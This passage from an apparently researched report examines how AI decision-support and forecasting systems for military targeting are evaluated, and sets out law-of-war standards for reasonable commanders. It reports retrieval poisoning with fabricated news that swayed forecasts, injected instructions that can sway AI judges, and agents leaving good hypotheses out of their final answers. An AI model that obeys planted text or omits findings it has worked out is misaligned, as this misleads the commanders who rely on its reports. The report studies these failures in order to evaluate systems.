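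The game also tests where a player looks for evidence. Burns measures this by the expected gain in information, which can be expressed in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the same sensor, checking a place with an even chance of attack removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average, while checking a place with a 5 per cent chance removes about 0.03. A player who keeps checking the less likely place is therefore using the sensor poorly, even if every conclusion they draw from it is sound.

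Burns also wanted players to face surprises. He defines "re-framing" as changing which hypothesis is most likely after seeing evidence that was improbable under the previous favorite. A system that decided early that the walled building was a command post might explain away the children who arrive each morning instead of re-framing.

The best decision is harder to define than the best probability estimate because the enemy, Red, also makes choices. Burns calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. He also derives a non-equilibrium solution. A real enemy may have habits that Blue could exploit by departing from its equilibrium strategy, so whether a decision counts as right depends on the opponent the evaluator assumes.

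ICArUS assessed models on both their success in the game and their "cognitive fidelity", which is how closely their reasoning resembled human reasoning, including human biases. A model could therefore get credit for repeating a typical human mistake. This scoring makes sense for research on the brain and might help designers predict where users will go wrong, but a system that advises a commander should avoid such mistakes.

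Invented scenarios suit language models because evaluators can produce hundreds of versions that no model has seen in training. Evaluators can also test for a specific error. In the earlier example, if two reports of a command post come from the same informant, the correct answer is 30 per cent, and an answer of 72 per cent shows that the system counted the same evidence twice. But the designer has to supply the likelihood ratios, and nobody knows them for a real informant. Burns linked the game's variables to 26 real cases of intelligence analysis, which makes the problems more realistic, but the numbers are still assumptions. A good score therefore shows that a system can combine evidence of known reliability, but not that it can judge how reliable the evidence is.

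### Past events

Evaluators can test a system on past events using real documents, including their gaps and false statements. They can give the system what analysts had on a certain date and compare its answer with what emerged later.

A language model may do well on a historical case because its training text included the outcome. A model that assesses Iraq's biological weapons programme from the reports of 2002 has probably learned from later text that the informant Curveball made up his claims. It could discount his claims for that reason and still write a convincing explanation based only on the 2002 reports. The evaluator would then credit the model with scepticism when it had relied on later information.

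Changing the names and places helps only partly, because a model may still recognise a famous case from its pattern of events. Evaluators can also ask the question without supplying any documents. If the model still answers correctly, the case is probably useless as a test, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the outcome was missing from the training text.

Events from after the model's training are safer test cases, but evaluators have to make sure that the developer hasn't since updated the model and that its search tool can't reach later articles. Even an old web page may contain a correction that its publisher added after the event. The choice of cases can also distort the result. Historians write more about surprise attacks than about quiet weeks, so a system that always predicts an attack could do well on a collection of famous cases.

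The cleanest method is to record a model's predictions before an event and compare them with what happens, but this is difficult when models change quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. A test begun at a model's release that depends on events six months ahead would finish five months after that deadline, when the model may no longer be in use.

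### Grading the report

Evaluators can grade a report about a building even if nobody ever learns what the building was. US intelligence has had a standard for this since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They should also be relevant to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier assessments, make accurate judgements and use visual material where it helps. The directive also gives numerical ranges for probability terms, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

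An evaluator writing a rubric describes what earns each mark. For its use of sources, an assessment might get no marks for saying "intelligence indicates a command post" and full marks for noting that both intelligence reports may come from one informant, who last visited the site three weeks ago.

Graders have to apply the rubric in the same way, and their raw rate of agreement can overstate how consistently they do so. Suppose two graders each pass 80 per cent of reports and agree on 80 per cent of them. If they had passed reports at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 68 per cent of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides their agreement above chance (12 points) by the maximum possible above chance (32 points). This gives 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

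The larger weakness is that a report can meet nearly every standard and still be wrong. Of the nine standards, only "makes accurate judgements" requires graders to know the truth. Language models also produce caveats and lists of alternatives very easily. Graders can make the test harder by checking each claim against the source files, or by planting a flaw in the files and seeing whether the report mentions it.

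Many graders find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to give each a mark. After enough comparisons, a statistical model can rank the systems that wrote the reports. In the common Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength, and the chance that a grader prefers system A's report to system B's is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If graders prefer A's reports 75 per cent of the time, A's strength is three times B's. The ranking only compares systems with each other, so even the top system's reports could be too poor to use.

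Experts are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. AI judges can read thousands of reports overnight, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and text that resembles their own. They may also miss the same errors as the system being tested if both learned from similar text. An instruction inside a report can also change the judge's verdict, just as a planted document can mislead the system being tested.

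Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by showing each pair in both orders and discarding any verdict that changes, or by having experts repeat a sample of the judge's work. Agreement with experts is still weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, because experts may also prefer a confident, well-written mistake. For dilemmas on which even experts disagree, DARPA's In the Moment programme compares an algorithm's choices with those of particular people.

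### Consistency checks

Evaluators can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a system gives a building a 70 per cent chance of being a command post and a 50 per cent chance of being a school, and it cannot be both, at least one figure is wrong. Evaluators can look for similar contradictions by rewording the question, changing the name of the town or reordering the reports, none of which should affect the answer.

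Ten reports can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so evaluators test a random sample. They also need to run the same order several times, because many language models give different answers to the same input. If a model's answer ranges from 68 to 72 per cent when the order stays the same, but from 45 to 85 per cent when the order changes, then order has a real effect.

Adding a second copy of a report already in the file should not change the answer either, but deleting the mention of armed guards, as in the earlier test of a model's explanation, should make "command post" less likely. Such tests can find faults with little effort. Passing them is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since a program that answers "command post, 80 per cent" to every question would stay consistent under rewording and reordering.

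### Testing people and software together

A better image model doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component or a whole system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. An analyst may ignore a good warning, or the software may save a minute at a step where there was already enough time.

CSET proposes a framework with three questions: whether everyone understands what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the person and the machine can do as a single system in this setting. If a planner used a tool trained to find vehicles to infer who was inside the walled building, the tool would fail the first question. The framework can rule out a use before anyone spends months measuring it, but does not produce a score.

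CSET also recommends that units be certified regularly, because software, staff and the battlefield all change. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations. Each unit would have an officer who records the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents.

Plans and forecasts are harder to evaluate than labels. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that an operator can check a label such as "tank" against the original sensor data, but can't know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. In his view, judging advice by whether it matches a commander's experience is no better, because it reinforces the commander's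 biases.

Pfaff would therefore also measure how well the people, software and data together fit their environment. Representational fit is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. An evaluator might ask staff to describe the walled building after using the display, and check whether they know that nobody has seen inside. Inferential fit is whether the system helps people form and test plausible explanations, such as a decoy that no one had considered. Adaptive fit is whether feedback improves decisions over time.

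These are useful things to observe in an exercise, where the organisers know the truth and can reveal it afterwards. Adaptive fit is the easiest to misjudge in war, because it depends on feedback that may never come. If nobody learns what the building was, a staff may become quicker and more confident while repeating the same mistake.

### Official trials and monitoring

The US Department of Defense divides its testing into two main kinds. Developmental testing checks a system while engineers are still building it. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this kind of testing for AI. Operational testing checks whether the forces that will use the system can do their work with it in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI.

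The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This data must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for false inputs, so that a system can't pass by memorising its training examples. Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its output and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The tests also include attacks such as "data poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the data that a system learns from.

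Differential testing, one technique in the manual, doesn't require a known answer. Testers run similar systems on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. The method can't reveal an error that all the systems share, and they may well share errors if they were trained on the same images.

Testing is supposed to continue after the system enters service. The manual calls for timely detection of "data drift", a change in the incoming data that makes past results a poor guide. For example, the enemy might move its command posts from walled buildings to basements. Testers should also support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version of the software. Monitoring can show that the data have changed or that users are overriding the system more often, but not whether the users were right to override it.

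As issued in December 2024, the manual does not cover generative AI, which produces new text or images, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both once the test procedures had matured. The manual therefore excludes the language models that now run in Maven, even though their test scores are the hardest to interpret.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that simulations and trials can only partly show how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. The organisation accepts that developers should improve systems step by step, but objects to doing so on real people. It adds that legal reviews of new weapons lack the information they need if testing falls behind.

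### The state of the Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, including 30 civilians, and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

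The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise. When a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months.

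Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had completed testing or been cancelled. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though they did not report a confirmed case.

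The Pentagon's AI office oversees the department's rules for responsible AI use. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's responsible-use division had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were still incomplete in April. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage.

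The department's AI strategy made tests easier to skip by creating a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate the AI it now adopts so quickly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability of AI one of its four main aims, but did not name an office to ensure reliability or direct any money to the work.

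Outsiders can also see less of the testing than before. The testing office has removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, although the law requires it to publish them online. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). In November, after the AI office changed its name and redesigned its website, experts asked it to publish the kind of information it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

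## How well do current systems reason from ambiguous evidence?

Most published tests of reasoning from ambiguous evidence use accident reports, company accounts or news, because real targeting files are secret. In these tests, language models have become very good at forecasting ordinary world events, and the best can propose plausible explanations for confusing facts. They are worse at using evidence that contradicts an explanation and at judging how far to trust a source. The field is young, and in 2024 *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues) was still exploring whether a language model with an added memory could help analysts connect people and plots across large files.

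### Proposing explanations

An analyst looking at the walled building first needs a list of things it might be. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases. None of the cases is military. They come from finished expert documents such as scientific papers, US accident investigations, company filings and engineers' accounts of computer failures. An AI system rewrote each document to remove the conclusion and keep the facts. The models under test then read the facts and proposed explanations, with evidence for each or a way to test it.

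A separate language model judged 15 models by comparing their answers to each case in pairs, in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each won about 71 per cent of their comparisons, while the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, won 9 per cent. The hypotheses from the original documents were also included, without being identified, and ranked fourth.

The judge assessed how well each answer fitted the facts, how much ground it covered and how useful it would be, but never checked which explanation was true. The result therefore doesn't mean that three models understood the accidents better than the investigators did. Human experts, who were also judging quality rather than truth, ranked the competitors in nearly the same order. They agreed with the judge on about 95 per cent of pairs overall, but on only about three-quarters in biomedical science.

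The ranking also depended on how the judge assessed the answers. When the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two answers, all the models' average scores were within one point of each other, and the hypotheses from the original documents ranked first.

In a second round, the models could use 12 structured techniques from intelligence work, including analysis of competing hypotheses, before answering. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58. For comparison, about 360 points separated the best model from the worst in the first round.

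The results behind that average differed by subject. In accident investigation, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, and the average gain across all 15 was 38 points. In biomedical science, 13 did worse. One likely reason is that many of the techniques are meant to produce more hypotheses, but the biomedical cases required a single one, whereas the accident cases allowed several. Identifying an unknown building is more like investigating an accident, so the accident result is mildly encouraging for military use. However, the judge rewarded breadth, and a longer list of explanations is useful only if it is more likely to include the true one.

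Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some systems worked out several good explanations in their notes but left them out of the final answer. In the case of the walled building, such a system might analyse the decoy hypothesis at length in its notes, then report only the command post and the school to the commander.

### Letting a model fill in the matrix

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, designed a method that breaks analysis of competing hypotheses into many small questions for a language model. The system receives a question, a fixed list of possible answers and a collection of news articles, and has to pick one answer. It works in five steps:

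1. For each pair of hypotheses, the model lists observable signs that would distinguish one from the other.
2. The model rates how each sign bears on each hypothesis, from "strongly implies" to "strongly disconfirms". Software turns the ratings into numbers between 1 and −1.
3. Software gives each sign a weight equal to the variance of its ratings, a measure of how much they differ between hypotheses. A sign that fits every hypothesis equally well gets a weight of zero.
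4. The system retrieves ten articles, and the model scores from 0 to 1 how clearly each article reports each sign.
5. Software adds up the results and picks the hypothesis with the highest total.

The total for hypothesis h is:

Score(h) = sum over all articles and signs of [weight of the sign] × [presence of the sign in the article] × [rating of the sign for h]

Suppose the model rates armed guards at the walled building 1 for a command post and −1 for a school, and rates children arriving each morning the opposite way. Both signs have a weight of 1. Antennas get the same rating for both hypotheses, so they don't affect the choice. If one report mentions guards fairly clearly (0.8) and another mentions children less clearly (0.5), the command post scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the school scores −0.3, so the system picks the command post.

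This scoring rule is better than counting inconsistencies, because it also counts supporting evidence and ignores useless evidence. But it has no prior, so a rare kind of building starts with the same score as a common one. It also adds up reports as if they were independent. If the search returned a second copy of the report about children, the command post would score −0.2 and the school 0.2, and the answer would change although there was no new information. The output is a single choice without a probability, so a commander couldn't tell whether the result was close.

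In an optional last stage, one agent argues for each hypothesis and another chooses the winner. The full system makes about 90 language model calls per question, compared with one for direct answering. It costs about three cents per question, roughly 60 times as much as direct answering.

It is unknown whether the evidence matrix makes a model's answers more accurate. *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* concludes that structured methods beat direct answering, but its results tables contain no scores for either. Its only finding comes from a pilot with 79 prediction-market questions, in which neither direct answering nor step-by-step reasoning beat the roughly 83 per cent accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Direct answering's poor result is not evidence that the matrix is better. The planned experiments use GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. Aperstein and colleagues also cite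 the British experiment with 50 analysts as showing that rigorous use of the older method reduces bias, though the trained analysts in that experiment were hardly more accurate than the others.

A tool can help an analyst weigh rival claims without choosing between them. *GroundWork* (2026) demonstrates a tool that retrieves evidence and marks in a matrix how each item bears on each claim. In one example, an analyst compares two opposed five-year judgements about dependence on China for magnets. Much of the evidence could not separate the two because it described problems that both took for granted, such as limited domestic magnet production. The matrix led the analyst to the question that could separate them, which was how fast domestic and allied factories could grow. A program that always had to choose one judgement would have hidden this result, which was the most useful one. The example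 was a demonstration and did not test the tool's accuracy.

### Meeting the standards for intelligence reports

John Borek and Seth Marcotte compared reports from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts' work, using the rating scale that US intelligence applies to its own reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, supported the research. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models got their highest ratings for analysing alternatives, explaining why a finding matters and arguing clearly. They had difficulty describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from assumptions and judgements.

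The university's summary gives no scores or model versions, so the size of these differences is unclear, and newer versions may do better. The pattern is still worrying because readers may trust a well-written report more than its sources justify.

Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, tried to prevent such problems by dividing the work among several AI agents. One agent planned the search and gave each source a trust score, which stayed with the information through to the final analysis. Another collected passages word for word without access to the intelligence question, so it could not look for support for a favoured answer. Other agents generated scenarios, tried to refute them and checked assumptions. Dimyanoglu concluded that the system did not work. One person's weekend project is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could build, but it shows that dividing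 the work sensibly among agents is not enough on its own.

### Reading change over time

Much military evidence consists of the same measurement repeated over time, such as the number of vehicles reaching a building each hour. *Testing Time* (2025), from NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, evaluated 13 models on such data. The models had to judge whether a description matched the data (recognition), choose which description fit (differentiation) and write a description themselves (generation).

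Text-only models did worst, and models built for time series did better. Models that process both text and images did best, though imperfectly, because they can read a graph as a picture. A designer could therefore improve a system by giving it a chart of the night traffic instead of a column of numbers.

NSPDI also found that models often became more convoluted and less reliable when they had more time to reason, and that they had trouble expressing uncertainty or documenting how they reached a conclusion. The tests date from 2025, and developers have since worked heavily on extended reasoning, so the finding about reasoning time may no longer hold. It is still a reason to test a system at several time limits instead of assuming that more time produces better answers.

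The tasks were also simpler than the work of an analyst, who has to explain a rise in traffic as well as describe it.

### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting provides the best evidence about reasoning under uncertainty, because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that directs its research. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent, with reasons.

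These systems caught up with experts faster than contest organisers expected. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said humans still outperformed AI models and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. From January to April, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a review from around that time, found that the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison so far.

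The Metaculus Cup is a separate, seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems. In spring 2026, a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. That rank overstates its performance, because most entrants answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters, 33rd place was below the middle. A specialised system from the start-up Preseen came third in the same contest, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

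Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions. Parity here means that the institute could not detect a statistically significant difference, so there could still be a small gap in either direction.

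A single win in an open contest may also be partly luck. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The questions also cover many topics, from data-centre laws to elections, so the overall rankings don't show how well the winners forecast wars. Governments are interested in using AI for such forecasts. The AI forecasting firm Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

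The largest advantage of these systems is how much they can read. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. Start-ups can also give a system only the data available on a past date, change its instructions and see whether its forecasts would have improved, a test that doesn't work on human forecasters because they can't forget what happened next.

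Military planners often need answers to conditional questions, such as "If we destroy the bridge, will the enemy withdraw by Friday?", rather than ordinary ones, such as "Will the enemy withdraw by Friday?" They want to know whether destroying the bridge would cause the withdrawal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best humans. A strong result in the Metaculus Cup is therefore limited evidence that a system can compare courses of action.

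### Calibration and overconfidence

A system's tournament ranking doesn't show how well calibrated it is. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured calibration for three forecasters built on small, freely available language models, using 500 forecasting-site questions with known outcomes. Only 15 per cent of the events had happened.

| Forecaster | Average probability | Calibration error | Brier score |
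|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model without news | 33% | 18 points | 0.159 |
| Same model with news | 49% | 34 points | 0.250 |
| Same model with news, base-rate instructions and a stricter article filter | 39% | 24 points | 0.184 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0 points | 0.127 |
| Prediction-market prices | not given | not given | 0.074 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a system gives and how often the events happen. News made the model's calibration worse, although it slightly improved its discrimination. The more articles the system found, the higher the probability it gave. Its average forecast was 20 per cent when it found none and 46 per cent when it found three to five. A military system with this fault would become more confident that a building was a command post as it collected more reports about the building, whatever those reports contained.

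Telling the forecaster to consider how often such events happen, and filtering articles more strictly, removed part of the error. The improved forecaster still did worse than a program that answered 15 per cent every time, although that program would have needed to know the base rate in advance and could not tell likelier events from less likely ones. The improved forecaster ranked about 74 per cent of pairs correctly, so rescaling its probabilities might have made it much more useful.

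These models are far smaller than the ones that win tournaments, so their errors are weak evidence of how well calibrated the leading systems are. There is less detailed evidence about the leading systems. Telling the Future observes that newer forecasting agents understand that probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but are sometimes still too confident in their reasoning and sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

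### Recurring failures

Language models sometimes invent evidence. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, describes threat reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency that contained AI-generated or otherwise incorrect references. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Officials had approved these documents for publication, so the errors had passed at least some human checks. In a briefing on the walled building, a similar error would be citing an intercept that does not exist.

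Requiring quotations only partly protects against unsupported claims. Aperstein and colleagues had one language model extract facts from news articles and another check them. The checker rated 15.5 per cent of the facts as clearly unsupported. When the system had to provide an exact quotation for each fact, and rejected any quotation that did not appear in the article, the figure fell only to 11.8 per cent. A genuine quotation may still not support the claim attached to it. Most of the remaining errors came from two websites that republished old stories as new, and almost disappeared when the researchers excluded those sites. The checker could have made mistakes, but the result suggests that the choice of sources can matter as much as the model.

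Models can also become fixated on an early explanation. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) studied AI agents that ran experiments to find the cause of a fault in scientific problems. Across 6,596 experiments, 24.1 per cent of the agents' choices could distinguish the true cause from an alternative, compared with 19.2 per cent for random choices. The agents usually found useful evidence anyway. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it, so they had time to change their minds, but they often settled on a diagnosis that their own results contradicted. An agent investigating the walled building might likewise record that children arrive every morning, order more drone passes and still report that the building is a command post.

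Zhong and colleagues found that weaker systems often gave only a few standard explanations, even when the facts supported a wider range. For example, such a system might suggest that a building with antennas near the front line is a command post, a barracks or an arms store, without mentioning that it could be a clinic or a radio station.

The pilot for *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* found a related bias towards predicting that events would not happen. The model correctly identified 96 per cent of the events that didn't happen but only 17 per cent of those that did. A warning system with the same error rates would rarely raise a false alarm on a quiet day, but it would miss most attacks.

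Changes in wording can alter an answer even when the evidence stays the same. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that forecasting ability varied with how the prompt framed the question. Recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others. In some cases the model relied too heavily on a rumour or on the latest event, and in others the meaning of a term shifted. For example, a system asked whether a building is a command post might read several reports of soldiers nearby and instead answer whether there is any military presence.

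False reports are the most serious problem for a system used against an enemy. Lu and Zhang added fabricated news articles to the collection that their forecasters searched. One fabricated article per question moved 56 per cent of the targeted forecasts across the 50 per cent mark, and five moved 69 to 73 per cent. Some of this movement was not due to the false content, because adding five balanced articles also moved 17 to 32 per cent of forecasts. The fabricated articles also worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37.

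In one case, the forecaster gave a 15 per cent chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, which did not happen. After being given five invented articles about missing reserves, the forecaster raised its estimate to 95 per cent.

False stories had practically the same effect on the forecasters whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. A careful analyst would give the two sources different likelihood ratios. The forecaster that was more accurate with honest news was also slightly easier to mislead, because its stricter filter removed genuine articles faster than false ones.

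Taking a separate forecast from each article and using the median cut the effect of five false articles by more than a third and also improved accuracy on genuine news. This method works best when most of the articles are genuine, which may not be the case for a subject that only the enemy has reason to write about.

### Secret, hostile and fast settings

Several of these results depend on conditions armed forces don't have. AI forecasters do well partly because they can read a vast amount of public text. Evidence about the walled building consists mainly of drone video, intercepted signals and a few secret reports, and there may be little more to read. HypoArena used only text, and its cases came from experts who had already selected the relevant facts.

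Forecasting companies can improve their systems by running them on thousands of past questions with known answers. Armed forces have far fewer such cases. Classified cases do have one advantage for testing, because a model's training text is less likely to include their outcomes.

An enemy has a strong motive to deceive a targeting system, while nobody has much reason to deceive the bots in a contest where the human entrants share a $5,000 prize. Lu and Zhang's tests are closer to war in this respect than any tournament, but they used news articles, and false radio signals or a coached informant may not have the same effect.

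Military use may also allow less time than evaluations do. Five minutes is quick for research on the year 2040, but the Pentagon wants its Agent Network to turn intelligence into options within seconds. A system that starts several agents, reads widely and compares the agents' conclusions may have to skip some of those steps to meet such a deadline. If it does, an evaluation without a time limit would test a more careful system than the one a commander would use.

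The age of the models also affects the results, some more than others. In forecasting, a judgement from early 2026 that AI was behind the best humans was out of date by September. Developers have since released successors to the models that led HypoArena, and the small models in the calibration tests were never among the best. Newer models may well propose better explanations and make fewer errors with probability.

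Better reasoning is less likely to solve the problem of planted reports. If a false report has a false label and is consistent with everything else in the file, nothing in the text would expose it, even to an excellent reasoner. Lu and Zhang therefore recommend checks outside the language model: confirming where each report came from, requiring corroboration from independent sources, and widening the stated uncertainty when sources disagree.

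## What does the law of war count as a reasonable decision?

Whether an attack breaks the law of war depends on what the commander knew or could have found out, and on what a reasonable commander could have decided on that basis. A commander who bombs the walled building and kills schoolchildren has not necessarily broken the law, while one who bombs it without checking may have, even if it was a command post.

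### The targeting rules

Most of the written rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its basic rule, distinction, requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

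A command post is normally a military objective and a school normally isn't, but a school can become one if officers move in. The walled building could be both, with a headquarters in the basement and families in the classrooms. It could then be a lawful target, but the attacker would have to count the expected harm to the families as civilian harm. Software that splits 100 per cent probability between "command post" and "school" can't represent a building that is both.

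Article 52 of the Protocol also requires forces to presume, in case of doubt, that a school, a house or another normally civilian object is not in military use. Article 50 likewise counts a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. The presumption for objects also depends on a building's normal purpose, so an attacker who doesn't know what the walled building used to be might argue that it doesn't apply, although a map entry reading "primary school" would defeat that argument.

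Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. Even seconds before a strike, they must call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, as it might be if a bus full of people arrived.

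The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are expectations, so the actual death toll doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful. On the usual reading, proportionality applies only after the attacker has identified a military objective, so a commander can't justify bombing a probable school by arguing that the small chance of hitting a headquarters outweighs the expected civilian harm.

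The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts distinction, precautions and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, but it differs on some details. A 2000 report by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia said the Protocol's definition of a military objective was generally accepted as customary law. The report also records an objection from W. Hays Parks, a senior US Army lawyer, that the definition neglects economic targets that sustain a war, such as export industries. The US government still takes the wider view that such targets can be military objectives.

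The American position on doubt has changed. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is closer to the Protocol, but it does not specify how strong the indication must be.

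### Where the reasonable commander comes from

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and destroyed almost everything that Soviet troops might use if they followed him, though they did not follow him far. An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted in 1948 that, in hindsight, the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but it judged his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him. It acquitted him on this charge and convicted him of other crimes. The judges asked whether the facts as he saw them could justify his action after he had considered the relevant factors and alternatives, so a sincere belief was not sufficient in itself.

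The ICTY report applied a similar idea to proportionality. The committee that wrote it for the tribunal's prosecutor thought the principle was easy to state but hard to apply. Attackers may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby doesn't protect an ammunition dump from attack. Between these extremes, attackers have to weigh human lives against military gains. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh them the same way, and suggested using the judgement of the "reasonable military commander". Such commanders might disagree in close cases, but the committee expected them to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

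One incident the ICTY committee reviewed shows how much can depend on a few seconds. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. A technical expert disputed NATO's account of how fast this happened, but the committee found that even on his figures the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and found no basis for investigating the first bomb. It was divided over whether the second was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

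A court gave the standard a firmer basis in 2003 when it tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They also interpreted the rule on doubt to mean that forces may not attack an object if it isn't reasonable to believe, on the information they have, that it contributes to military action.

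The case also showed that the standard has limits. Shells had hit a crowd of about 200 people watching a football match, including soldiers and many children. The judges found that even an attack aimed at the soldiers would clearly have been excessive.

### What the standard requires

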